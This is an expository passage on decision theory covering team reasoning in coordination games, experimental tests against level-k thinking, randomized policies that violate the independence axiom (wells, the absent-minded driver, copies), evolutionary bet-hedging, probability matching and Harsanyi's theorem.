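If the other player picks High with probability q, High is worth 2q to her and Low is worth 1 − q, so High is better only if q is above 1/3. To estimate q, she has to predict what he will do. But his choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do, so neither has a reason to choose until the other has one. Knowing that they are both rational doesn't help, since a rational player who expects Low picks Low.

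A player might treat her partner's two options as equally likely, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low 1/2. Colman and Gold reject this solution because her partner could reason the same way and would then choose High for certain, contradicting her assumption. Perfectly rational players therefore can't justify High this way. Ordinary people may still reason like this, so experimenters have had to test it as a rival to team reasoning.

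The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. They admitted that this was a stopgap that explained nothing, and Harsanyi soon abandoned it.

### Why caring about the other player doesn't help

Enough concern for the other player makes cooperation the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but it makes no difference in Hi-Lo. If each player adds a fraction a of the other's payoff to her own, every payoff is multiplied by 1 + a. Adding all of it, for example, turns payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0. High is still her better choice only if the probability q that the other player picks High is above 1/3, and both picking Low is still an equilibrium. The neighbours in the burning building are already unselfish and want the same thing, so there is no conflict of interest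 for altruism to remove.

A utility function that includes universalization can solve the problem in Hi-Lo. *Homo moralis* gives weight k to what would happen if both players did as she does. If the other player picks Low, High is worth 2k to her and Low is worth 1. When k is above 1/2, she therefore prefers High whatever the other player does. The difficulty with Hi-Lo thus applies to utility functions that depend only on what the players actually receive.

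A team reasoner needs no such addition. She compares the four possible pairs of choices, sees that both picking High is best for the two players together, and picks High. Roemer's simple Kantian would do the same, but he considers only plans in which everyone acts alike. A team reasoner also considers plans in which members do different things, such as one holding a ladder while another climbs it.

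### Bacharach and the "we" frame

According to Bacharach, people reason as a team when they frame a problem in terms of "we". A frame is the set of concepts someone uses to think about a problem, and a person can ask what we should do only if her frame includes "we". He suggested that this concept tends to come to mind when people depend strongly on each other, for example when cooperation would leave two people both better off than the equilibrium they would otherwise reach.

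Social psychologists have found that people identify more with a group, and cooperate more, if an experimenter merely draws attention to something they share. In one method, the experimenter tells a group of women that the study compares men with women. The philosopher Frank Hindriks takes such findings as evidence that team reasoning doesn't require strong interdependence. But Colman and Gold also cite experiments in which a shared threat or promise made people identify with a group more than similarity did.

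Bacharach also allowed that only some of the players may identify with the group. In his model, each player does so with probability ω, and those who identify know the value of ω. They follow the plan with the best expected result for the group, given that some players may not follow it.

The stag hunt shows how this works. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both go after hares. If only one goes after the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. Suppose the group's payoff is the sum of the two, and anyone who doesn't identify with the pair hunts hares. If those who do identify hunt the stag, the expected total is

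18ω² + 16ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)².

This is more than 14, the total if both hunt hares, only when ω is above 3/4. A hunter who considers only his own payoff needs to be more confident, because hunting the stag is better for him only if the chance that the other hunts it is above 7/8.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bacharach's team reasoner may cooperate even if she is certain that the other player will defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she gets nothing if she cooperates alone, but the pair's total is 5, compared with 2 if they both defect.

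### Sugden and mutual assurance

Sugden's team reasoner wouldn't make this sacrifice. She reasons as a team member only if she has reason to believe that the others will too and that everyone will benefit. A player benefits if she gets more than her benchmark, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma the benchmark is 1, because a defector gets at least that much. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so two people who trust each other to reason as a team will cooperate.

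Sugden also rejects the idea that a team must maximize a common utility function. Suppose we raise the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 9. The pair's total is then highest when one player defects and the other cooperates, so a team that maximized the total would want one member to accept a payoff of 0. Sugden's team would still aim for 3 each, because a member who got 0 would fall below her benchmark of 1.

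His condition protects team reasoners from exploitation, but it risks bringing back the circular reasoning in Hi-Lo. If each player reasons as a team member only when she expects the other to, they may both wait for assurance. Two colleagues can get that assurance from having cooperated many times before. Strangers meeting once have less basis for it, yet almost everyone in experiments picks High. Bacharach's version explains more of this behaviour, but it lets a team reasoner knowingly do badly for herself. Colman and Gold suggest that both kinds of team reasoning may exist.

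### Anderson's argument from identity

Anderson also changes who is choosing, in order to explain what Sen called commitment. The same woman can face a choice as an individual, as a member of her family or as a citizen. According to Anderson, her identity determines which principle of choice is rational for her. If she regards herself as an isolated individual, it is rational to maximize her own expected utility, but if she regards herself as one of a group acting together, it is rational to follow a principle that the group would have reason to adopt. So two people who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma for this reason are not each optimizing an individual preference.

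The first premise, that people act under different identities, is hard to deny. People often say they are acting for the good of their family or department. These claims may be self-flattering, but the psychologists' experiments on group identification are firmer evidence.

Anderson's second premise, that the rational principle depends on identity, works only if identifying with a group changes the question a person asks as well as what she wants. Someone can adopt a group's goals and still ask what she herself should do to achieve them. The neighbours in the burning building could identify with each other in this way and still find no reason to pick High.

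Hi-Lo gives some support to this stronger premise, because people who ask the group's question do better by their own individual standards too. The prisoner's dilemma gives less support, because a player who expects the other to cooperate would get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. She therefore needs a reason to see herself as a member of the pair. If her reason is that doing so benefits her, the individual principle is more basic. If she simply sees herself that way, then two people with the same preferences and beliefs could rationally choose differently. That is a coherent view of rationality, but it gives a player who doesn't identify with the pair no reason to cooperate.

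The conclusion also depends on what "optimizing an individual preference" means. A person can decide without consulting her own ranking, and a utility function may still fit her choices. A player who picks High because it is the best plan for the pair has also made the best individual reply to someone who picks High. If she cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, we can make a utility function fit by redescribing the outcome as "doing my part", as we did with Ruth's refusal. So Anderson's argument supports at most the claim that the individual is sometimes the wrong unit of choice.

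### Testing team reasoning against its rivals

The main rival explanation to team reasoning is level-k thinking, which cognitive hierarchy theory develops further. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and picks either at random or whichever option stands out. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player who expects a random choice picks High, and so do players at every higher level. Team reasoning also predicts High, so we can't tell which theory is right from how often people choose it.

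Experimenters have looked for games in which the theories predict different choices. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports two experiments, one using realistic stories and the other using five abstract games. Each abstract game gave both players three options and had a single Nash equilibrium, which was worse for both players than another possible outcome. In all five games, most participants chose the option that led to the better outcome.

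Colman and Gold describe this outcome as better than every other outcome in the game. That can't be right, because then no player could gain by moving away from it, which would make it a Nash equilibrium. Since at least one player must have been able to gain by choosing differently, these games resembled a prisoner's dilemma more than Hi-Lo in this respect. That makes it harder to rule out concern for the other player as an explanation.

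The commentary *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* argues that the stories in the first experiment couldn't distinguish team reasoning from a general wish to benefit others. It suggests that in the second experiment, some participants were team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory.

Another possible explanation is that people expect others to choose as they do. A Hi-Lo player with this expectation thinks she will get 2 by picking High and 1 by picking Low, although her choice doesn't influence the other player's. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) argue in their reply to critics, *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, that this theory fails to predict the intuitively obvious choice in simple games where the best outcome for the team is asymmetric. For example, when only one partner should climb the ladder, the one who climbs it should not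 expect the other to climb it too.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested team reasoning against the version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level-0 players choose what catches their eye. One of its two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

In one of their games, two people had to match on one of four items, labelled 10, 10, 10 and 9, and each won the number they matched on. The most common choice was 9. Team reasoning can explain this, because two people who each aim for a 10 match only a third of the time and win 3.33 on average, whereas two who pick the 9 always win 9. But Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal points revisited* that a level-1 player would also pick the 9 if she thinks of her options as "any 10" and "the 9" and expects the other player to choose between them at random.

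Bardsley and Ule therefore used a game that the economist Herbert Gintis had proposed. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount; otherwise, each loses the larger of the two. The pair does best if both name 10. Against someone who picks at random, though, naming 10 loses 8 on average, while naming 2 or 3 loses only 5.2. Both players always get the same payoff, so concern for the other's payoff can't explain their choices.

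Participants played the game in two ways. In one, a computer chose at random for one of the two players, and the other player knew this. In the other, both players chose for themselves. Bardsley and Ule report that the results were inconsistent with the theory that people treat others as choosing at random. The most common behaviour was consistent with team reasoning, although some choices fitted neither theory. In harder versions, where participants had more reason to doubt that others would work out the best plan, a few people seemed to treat the other player's choice as random.

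This is strong evidence against one version of level-k thinking, but other versions can still explain the result. For example, if level-0 players are drawn to the largest prize, level-1 players will name 10 as well. Someone who expects others to choose as she does will also name 10.

Level-1 reasoning, a form of level-k thinking, predicted choices best in experiments that Colman, Briony Pulford and Catherine Lawrence reported in 2014, especially in games with four options per player. Team reasoning also helped to explain choices in games of both sizes. Most of the games were asymmetric, and none had an outcome that was best for both players. David Butler's experiments in 2012 were consistent with team reasoning in general but not with Bacharach's model, because the calculated values of ω didn't predict how many people would make the team choice.

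Colman and Gold conclude that team reasoning has the strongest support across experiments. They are among its leading advocates, and their review includes several results that favour rival theories. The evidence is easier to explain if different people reason in different ways, and perhaps if the same person reasons differently in different games.

### Who belongs to the team

The best plan for a group depends on who is in it. Bandiera's fruit pickers could act as a team and slow down together, but a team that included the farmer might decide that the pickers should speed up. Membership also matters among people in identical positions, such as the ten fishers. Suppose they divide into teams, and each team maximizes its members' total earnings while taking everyone else's effort as given.

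| How the ten reason | Effort per person | Earnings per person |
|---|---|---|
| As ten individuals | 10 | 100 |
| As one team of ten | 5.5 | 302.5 |
| As two teams of five | 7.3 | 269 |
| As one team of five and five individuals | 3.1 in the team, 15.7 outside it | 49 in the team, 247 outside it |

Two teams of five do nearly as well as a single team of ten. But if only five people form a team, its members earn about half of what they would earn if all ten acted as individuals, because they cut back and the other five fish more in response. A fisher can't use team reasoning to work out which of these groups is hers. Bacharach leaves that question to psychology, since the answer depends on which "we" she has in mind. People may therefore leave out someone they ought to include.

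### Why a member doesn't free-ride

Free-riding is a problem at the lake, where a fisher could earn about three times as much by breaking the team's plan while the others keep to it. It isn't a problem in Hi-Lo, because a player who expects the other to pick High wants to pick High too.

A team reasoner doesn't consider this option, because her plan covers all ten efforts and the group would earn less if she fished more. But she can still switch to thinking as an individual. Bacharach accepted that a player in a prisoner's dilemma might identify with the pair when she notices the benefit of mutual cooperation, and return to individual reasoning when she notices that the other player could double-cross her. The economist Alessandra Smerilli later extended the theory to cover this switching. We can therefore infer little from experience with Hi-Lo about whether people will keep to a plan they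 could profit from breaking.

### Whether the group has its own utility function

If the fishers choose the combination of efforts with the highest total earnings, they seem to be maximizing a utility function that belongs to the group. Bacharach accepted this and built expected utility theory into his model. He required only that the group's function satisfy the Pareto criterion, which ranks an outcome higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The criterion ranks High above Low, but it doesn't determine whether a pair in the prisoner's dilemma should rank 3 each above 5 for one and nothing for the other. To compare those outcomes, the pair needs a way to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss.

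On Bacharach's view, team reasoning is still utility maximization, but the group does the maximizing instead of the individual. This doesn't require a group mind, because each member still makes her own decision. Team reasoning also takes more than each member adopting the group's utility function. If both Hi-Lo players adopted it and each looked for her best reply to the other, they would still have no reason to pick High over Low. They also have to choose as members of a pair. A real group's preferences may not be orderly enough for a utility function to represent them.

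A group's best plan can also differ from what universalization permits. At the keen lake, Ruth and her twenty neighbours all want the new hook but don't use it, and together they catch 210 fish a week. The lake can sustain five hooks, so if exactly five of them used one, they would catch 5 × 15 + 16 × 10 = 235. A team that wants as many fish as possible should prefer this plan. But it has no reason to choose any particular five people, and if the members can't talk to each other, Ruth can't tell whether she should be one of the five.

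## Why the best policy for a group can break the independence axiom

Ruth and her twenty neighbours could each roll a die and use the hook only on a six. On average, three or four of them would use it, and they wouldn't have to talk first. A rule like this is a policy, which determines what everyone who follows it does, either with certainty or at random. The best policy for a group can involve chance even if nobody values chance for its own sake, and a person who follows such a policy seems to violate the independence axiom.

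### Two wells

Nora and Sam each need water in the morning and can walk to either of two wells. The wells fill slowly, so if both go to the same one, they get only mud. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose different wells and 0 otherwise. They can't talk beforehand, and their situations are identical, so any reasoning that leads Nora to the first well leads Sam there too.

Suppose both follow the policy "go to the first well with probability p", each using a private coin or die. Nora is at the first well and Sam at the second with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. Each therefore expects

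p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0 if p is 0 or 1, 3/8 if p is 1/4 or 3/4, and 1/2 if p is 1/2. A fair coin is the best they can do.

Now suppose Nora values each of her options by what would happen if they both chose it. Going to either well is worth 0, because Sam would be there too. She is indifferent between the wells but strictly prefers the coin toss, which is worth 1/2.

This violates independence, under which a coin toss between two options can't be better than both. *Homo moralis* also violated independence in the prisoner's dilemma once she could toss a coin.

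If independence held, the value of the policy would be a weighted average of the values of the two wells, which is 0 for every p. The actual value contains the product p(1 − p) because p applies to both people's choices. A higher p makes Nora more likely to go to the first well and more likely to find Sam there.

Some theories reject independence but keep a weaker condition. *On The Independence Axiom* describes one called betweenness, under which any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Theories with this condition can explain the choices in Allais's problem but not Nora's, because her mixture is better than both of the options in it.

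The wells example also shows why it matters whether we universalize acts or policies. It would be bad if everyone went to the first well and bad if everyone went to the second, so a villager who asked only about these two acts could never fetch water, a difficulty similar to the one in Singer's example of the dentists. If she instead asks which policy she would want both villagers to follow, the answer is the coin toss.

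### What the pair still maximizes

The violation disappears if we describe what happens to both people. There are four joint outcomes, and the table compares two ways of using coins. With private coins, Nora and Sam each toss their own. With a shared coin, they see the same toss and both go to the first well on heads and the second on tails.

| Joint outcome | Payoff to each | Probability with private coins | Probability with a shared coin |
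|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the first well | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Nora at the first, Sam at the second | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Sam at the first, Nora at the second | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both at the second well | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Expected payoff to each | | 1/2 | 0 |

The shared coin is a true mixture of "both go to the first well" and "both go to the second". Both plans are worth 0, and so is the mixture, as independence requires. Private coins give a different lottery, in which half the probability falls on outcomes that neither plan can produce. The pair ranks all these lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

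The coins help only when they land differently. If r is the correlation between two fair coins, the chance that Nora and Sam go to different wells is (1 − r)/2. This is 0 for a shared coin, 1/2 for private coins, and 1 for coins that always land opposite ways, which amounts to giving the two people different roles. If Nora and Sam could agree on roles, they would not need a coin, except perhaps to decide fairly who gets the nearer well.

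### Acts and policies

The wells case violates the assumption that Nora is choosing just her own act. If she were, she would take Sam's behaviour as given. Suppose he goes to the first well with probability q. Going there is then worth 1 − q to her, and going to the second well is worth q. If she chooses the first with probability p, her expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a weighted average of the values of the two wells, so she satisfies independence. If Sam tosses a fair coin, she expects 1/2 from either well and 1/2 from tossing a coin herself, so as an individual she is indifferent between tossing and picking a well.

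The violation arises only if we list Nora's options as an individual would (first well, second well, toss) but value them as rules for two people. Independence concerns mixtures that yield one option's consequences with some probability and another's otherwise. Randomizing between Nora's acts produces such a mixture when Sam's behaviour is fixed, and so does randomizing between joint plans for the pair. A rule that has each person randomize separately does not, because it also changes the chance that the other person is at the first well, and the consequences of going there depend on that chance.

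Nora's preference makes more sense as part of a plan for two people. We could still find an individual utility function that fits it by redescribing the outcomes, so that "the first well after a coin toss" differs from "the first well for certain". But the outcomes would then include the probabilities that the lotteries are supposed to supply, and we could no longer use her utilities for the two wells to work out how she values a chance of each.

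### The absent-minded driver

One person can face the same problem if she can't coordinate with herself. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will have to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has passed another.

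If he plans to exit, he will always do so at the first exit and get 0. If he plans to continue, he will end up at the motel and get 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random device each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A coin toss at each exit is worth 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3, more than either of his definite plans. If he listed his options as "exit", "continue" and mixtures of the two, he would violate independence as Nora does.

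Tossing a single coin in the bar wouldn't help him. If he used it to choose between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be only 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. He gets home only if he does different things at the two exits, just as Nora and Sam get water only if they go to different wells.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver's preferences over final results satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They also give a proof, which they credit to J. R. Isbell (1957), that such a person can always do as well with a definite plan as with a random one, unless he can face the same choice twice in one sequence of events without being able to tell the two occasions apart. If he can, randomizing is strictly better for some payoffs. Isbell had in mind an organization whose many agents share interests but act on different occasions. The organization may have to give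 them all one simple instruction, or they may be unable to communicate. On this reading, the driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are two agents with the same instruction.

The example became famous because the driver can want to abandon his plan even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. Suppose he plans to continue and then reaches an exit. He can't tell which one it is, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth 2 to him, which is more than the 1 he expects from continuing to the motel, so he wants to exit.

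The best random plan doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so when he reaches an exit he should think it 60% likely to be the first. If he keeps that belief and looks for the best new probability to use from then on, he should continue with probability only 1/3. But a driver who always followed this new rule would be at the first exit 75% of the times he reached one. The driver's belief about where he is depends on his policy, and he is using that belief to revise the policy. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, by contrast, assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the act.

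The conflict disappears if the driver treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, so that he will continue there with probability 2/3 whatever he does now. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Following the plan is therefore as good as anything else he could do, and the same is true of Nora when Sam tosses a fair coin.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this reasoning appealing but not always valid, and take no firm view of the paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues for modeling such problems so that the driver never faces two indistinguishable decisions on the same path. These disagreements matter for exploitation arguments, which often depend on people abandoning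 their plans, but they don't change the value of the plan the driver makes in the bar.

### Not knowing which person you are

The driver knows what the road is like but not where he is on it. Philosophers call this indexical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about one's own place or time in the world. In a forum post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the axiom makes no sense when the probabilities represent this kind of uncertainty.

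The usual case for independence is that only one outcome of a gamble happens. If a coin lands heads, what you would have got on tails shouldn't affect what you want. He argues that this doesn't apply when you are unsure which of two people you are, because both of them exist. What happens to one can affect the other, or how much you care about what happens to the other.

In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

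Suppose that exactly one of the two vaccines works, and that each is equally likely to work. If you both press A or both press B, the chance that someone is protected is 1/2. If you both press C, the chance is 1. If you each privately toss a coin to choose between A and B, the chance is 3/4, because you choose different vaccines half of the time. Pressing C gives you individually a half chance of each vaccine, yet you prefer it to getting either vaccine for certain.

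Wei Dai pointed out that "I get vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because its value depends on what the other person gets. If we instead describe the result for both people, the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. He took this as a sign that expected utility theory may not apply to indexical uncertainty.

The example seems to support a narrower conclusion. Button C guarantees that the two of you get different vaccines, so it is not a mixture of "both get A" and "both get B". Ordinary expected utility theory recommends C when applied to what happens to both people. The theory fails only if we treat the chance of being one person or the other like the chance of a coin landing heads.

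Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, proposed comparing whole strategies and letting each person play a part in the best one. Not knowing which person you are then limits the strategies available, because a strategy has to prescribe the same act in situations you can't tell apart. Nesov also suggested that independence is only an approximation under ordinary uncertainty, since an agent might make bargains with counterparts in worlds that never became real. Another commenter objected that if your possible futures seem to interact, you have represented them incorrectly. This dispute doesn't affect the wells and vaccines examples, because in both the other person exists.

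### Wet years and dry years

Natural selection can favour random behaviour for a similar reason. In 1982, Cooper and Kaplan described "adaptive coin-flipping", in which animals or plants of the same type behave differently by chance and their type does better as a result. Brennan and Lo (2011) give a simple model of this in *The Origin of Behavior*. Each individual lives for one period, chooses once between two acts, reproduces without a mate, and dies. Its offspring inherit its probability of choosing each act.

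Suppose each animal in a population nests either on a hillside or in a valley. In wet years the valley floods, so a hillside nest yields 3 offspring and a valley nest yields none. In dry years the hillside has no water, so a valley nest yields 3 and a hillside nest yields none. Three quarters of years are wet. The animals can't predict the weather, which is the same for all of them.

An animal that nests on the hillside has 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring on average, compared with 0.75 in the valley. But a type that always nests on the hillside will die out in the first dry year. If 75% of a large population nests on the hillside, the population multiplies by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 in a wet year and by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 in a dry one.

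In four typical years, three wet and one dry, this population multiplies by 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.75, or about 8.5. That is the same as growing by a factor of 1.71 every year. This factor is the geometric mean of the yearly factors, which is the fourth root of their product. The type with the highest geometric mean takes over in the long run.

| Share nesting on the hillside | Average offspring per animal | Long-run growth factor per year |
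|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.875 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 |

The best share follows from the logarithm of the growth factor. If a fraction f nests on the hillside and the chance of a wet year is p, the average logarithm is

p log(3f) + (1 − p) log(3(1 − f)).

Its slope is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. The best policy therefore matches the probabilities of the weather, and would still do so if successful nests yielded 2 or 10 offspring instead of 3.

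The type that always nests on the hillside has the higher expected population at every future date. After ten years, its expected number of descendants per animal is about 3,325, compared with 537 for the mixed type. But that average is high only because there is a 5.6% chance that no dry year has occurred by then, in which case each animal has 59,049 descendants. Otherwise the hillside type has died out. The mixed type typically has about 213 descendants per animal.

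If we rank policies by long-run growth, always nesting on the hillside and always nesting in the valley are equally bad, because both end in extinction. A mixture is better than either, as it was at the wells. The axioms again hold if we describe what happens to the whole group. The logarithm of the yearly growth factor is an ordinary utility function over what happens to the type, and the successful type maximizes its expected value. Each animal must also toss its own coin. If one shared toss sent them all to the hillside or all to the valley, the type would die out the first time the toss was wrong for the weather.

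### Why shared risk matters

The argument depends on all the animals facing the same weather. Suppose instead that each nest succeeds or fails independently, with a 75% chance of success on the hillside and 25% in the valley. In a large population, about three quarters of the hillside nests succeed every year, so a type that always nests there reliably grows by a factor of about 2.25. Sending a quarter of the animals to the valley would reduce this to 1.875, so the act that is best for an individual is also best for its type.

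Okasha's (2011) *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* uses harsh winters as an example of shared risk and predators as an example of independent risk, though most real dangers are partly both. It compares animals that always leave 5 offspring with animals that leave either 1 or 9, with equal chances. If each risky animal gambles separately, both types average about 5 offspring in a large population and neither outgrows the other. If one coin toss decides for all the risky animals in each generation, their long-run growth factor is √(1 × 9) = 3, and the safe type takes over. Here too, each risky animal's expected number of offspring is 5 whether or not the risk is shared.

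*A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) finds that a fixed environment selects the type with the most expected offspring, which leads to expected utility maximization. A randomly changing environment selects a type that dislikes risks shared by everyone more than independent ones, and its choices between gambles don't satisfy the expected utility theorem. The value of a gamble then depends on whether other individuals win or lose at the same time, as well as on its prizes and probabilities.

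Later work suggests that the form of the risk also matters. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models a population that grows continuously and distinguishes gradual changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly reduce the population. In that model, the part of the evolved utility that deals with gradual changes is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A dry year that destroys every hillside nest looks more like a disaster, so the nesting example may exaggerate how often evolved preferences depart from expected utility.

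### Whether the individual makes a sacrifice

A valley-nesting animal seems to give up offspring for the good of its type, since its expected number of offspring is 0.75 instead of 2.25. Brennan and Lo report that Cooper and Kaplan interpreted such behaviour as a form of altruism. The biologist Alan Grafen rejected this reading. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), he argues that we should count an animal's offspring relative to the rest of the population, because ten offspring are a larger contribution to a small generation than to a large one.

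In the population where 75% nest on the hillside, the average animal has 2.25 offspring in a wet year, and a hillside animal has 3, which is 4/3 of the average. In a dry year the average is only 0.75, so a valley animal's 3 offspring are 4 times the average. The expected number of offspring relative to the average is 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 on the hillside and 0.25 × 4 = 1 in the valley. Neither animal makes a sacrifice, because each does as well as it can given what the others do.

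Biologists often call this kind of random behaviour bet-hedging, by analogy with a gambler who spreads her money over several bets. Grafen thinks the analogy is misleading if the gambler is meant to be an individual animal. He imagines a very large population of mothers who divide their effort between offspring suited to wet years and offspring suited to dry ones. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A mother who always divides her effort equally does no better than one who randomly puts 40% or 60% into the offspring for wet years. The second mother's own results vary more, but these variations cancel out across all the mothers of her type.

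Okasha draws a different conclusion from similar mathematics. He uses John McNamara's result that the winning type maximizes a weighted average of offspring, using weights that differ from the true probabilities. Each state's weight is proportional to its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state. In the nesting example, this gives 0.75/2.25 for wet years and 0.25/0.75 for dry ones. Both equal 1/3, so wet and dry years get equal weight even though wet years are three times as common. Okasha points out that theories of choice without the independence axiom often alter weights in a similar way, and concludes that evolution is closer to those theories than to expected utility theory.

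The same behaviour is best under both readings. Grafen divides the number of offspring by the population average, while Okasha adjusts the probabilities instead. Whether the individual counts as an expected-utility maximizer therefore depends on what we treat as its outcome, as it did for Ruth and the dinner guest.

Okasha also mentions experiments in which rats violated independence much as people do, and suggests a common evolutionary origin. The similarity makes it less likely that the human pattern comes only from culture or confusion about numbers. But it doesn't show that shared environmental risk produced the pattern, since features of how animals learn about rewards could also have produced it.

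### Probability matching in people

Brennan and Lo use the nesting argument to explain probability matching, a habit that psychologists have studied since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on. One comes on 75% of the time, at random. A participant who always picked this light would be right 75% of the time, but many pick it on about 75% of trials and the other light on the rest. They are then right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

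The evidence that other animals match probabilities is less clear than Brennan and Lo suggest. They cite matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and infer that the habit may be very old, but George Wolford and colleagues (2004) described animals other than humans as tending to choose the more frequent option every time. Brennan and Lo also equate probability matching with Herrnstein's matching law, under which animals divide their responses among sources in proportion to the rewards received from each. An animal that always chooses the better option satisfies that law without matching probabilities, because all its responses go to one source and all its rewards come from that source.

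Their model predicts exact matching only in some environments. If an animal that nests in the wrong place has half an offspring on average instead of none, the best share on the hillside rises from 75% to 85%. With one offspring, the best share is 100%, and random behaviour no longer has an advantage. Brennan and Lo suggest that such differences could explain why experimenters don't always find matching.

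Psychologists have offered explanations that don't refer to reproduction. One is that participants are looking for a pattern. Someone who suspects that the lights follow a hidden sequence must sometimes guess the rarer light, because a perfect prediction would include it. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler (2008) found that people who matched when the sequence was random were more likely to discover a pattern when there was one. On this explanation, matching leads to more wrong guesses when the sequence is random, but it comes from a search for patterns that is often worthwhile outside the laboratory.

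Another explanation is that participants haven't worked out the better strategy or don't care enough to use it. David Shanks and colleagues (2002) gave participants substantial payments, regular feedback and long practice, and many of them learned to choose the more frequent option nearly every time. Richard West and Keith Stanovich (2003) found that students who used this strategy scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who matched.

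These results fit the psychological explanations better than the evolutionary one. There is no special reason to expect an inherited tendency to match to weaken when the stakes rise. Brennan and Lo say that natural selection doesn't favour one act over another when neither affects reproduction, so their model makes no prediction about guessing lights for small change. The model explains why related animals that each make a single choice should differ from one another, but not why one person should switch back and forth over hundreds of guesses. An ancient tendency to vary behaviour might still contribute to matching, but these experiments give little reason to think so.

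### Explaining a disposition and justifying it

Even if evolution explained probability matching, it wouldn't show that matching is rational. A participant who is paid for correct guesses does best by always choosing the more frequent light, and the survival of ancestors who varied their behaviour gives her no reason to do otherwise. Brennan and Lo make the same point about loss aversion, the tendency to take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They argue that natural selection could have produced it, but note that professional traders regard it as a costly mistake.

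Nora and Sam, by contrast, can justify the coin-toss policy by what they want, without knowing how people came to think of it. Each wants water, and each gets more of it if both follow this policy than if both follow any other policy that treats them alike. Nora still can't make herself better off by tossing a coin when Sam is already tossing his, so her reason for tossing has to come from the policy for both of them.

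Nobody chooses the policy in the nesting example. The animals don't compare growth rates, and their type has no wishes of its own. But someone else could care about the type's survival. Brennan and Lo suggest that if survival is the aim and the future is uncertain, it may be wise to reduce the risks that all members of a population share, for example by protecting biodiversity. A conservationist placing nest boxes for an endangered species would therefore have good reason to put some in the valley, even though a single box would be more likely to succeed on the hillside.

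## Fairness and disagreement inside a group

Nora and Sam both want to end up at different wells, so they only need to coordinate. In most groups, members also disagree about what the group should aim for. In Nora and Sam's case, the axioms held once we described what happened to both of them. But when a group tries to be fair to members who want different things, its choices can violate the independence axiom even if we describe what happens to every member.

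### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, held that a group's preferences should obey the same axioms as a person's. His theorem assumes that each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's do too, and that the group ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good for everyone. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls this unanimity condition Ex-Ante Pareto. "Ex ante" means that we judge the prospects before knowing how any gamble turns out.

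Under these assumptions, the group ranks every lottery L by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities:

W(L) = α₁EU₁(L) + α₂EU₂(L) + … + αₙEUₙ(L).

The weights are all positive if the group must also strictly prefer a lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Segal states this condition in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*.

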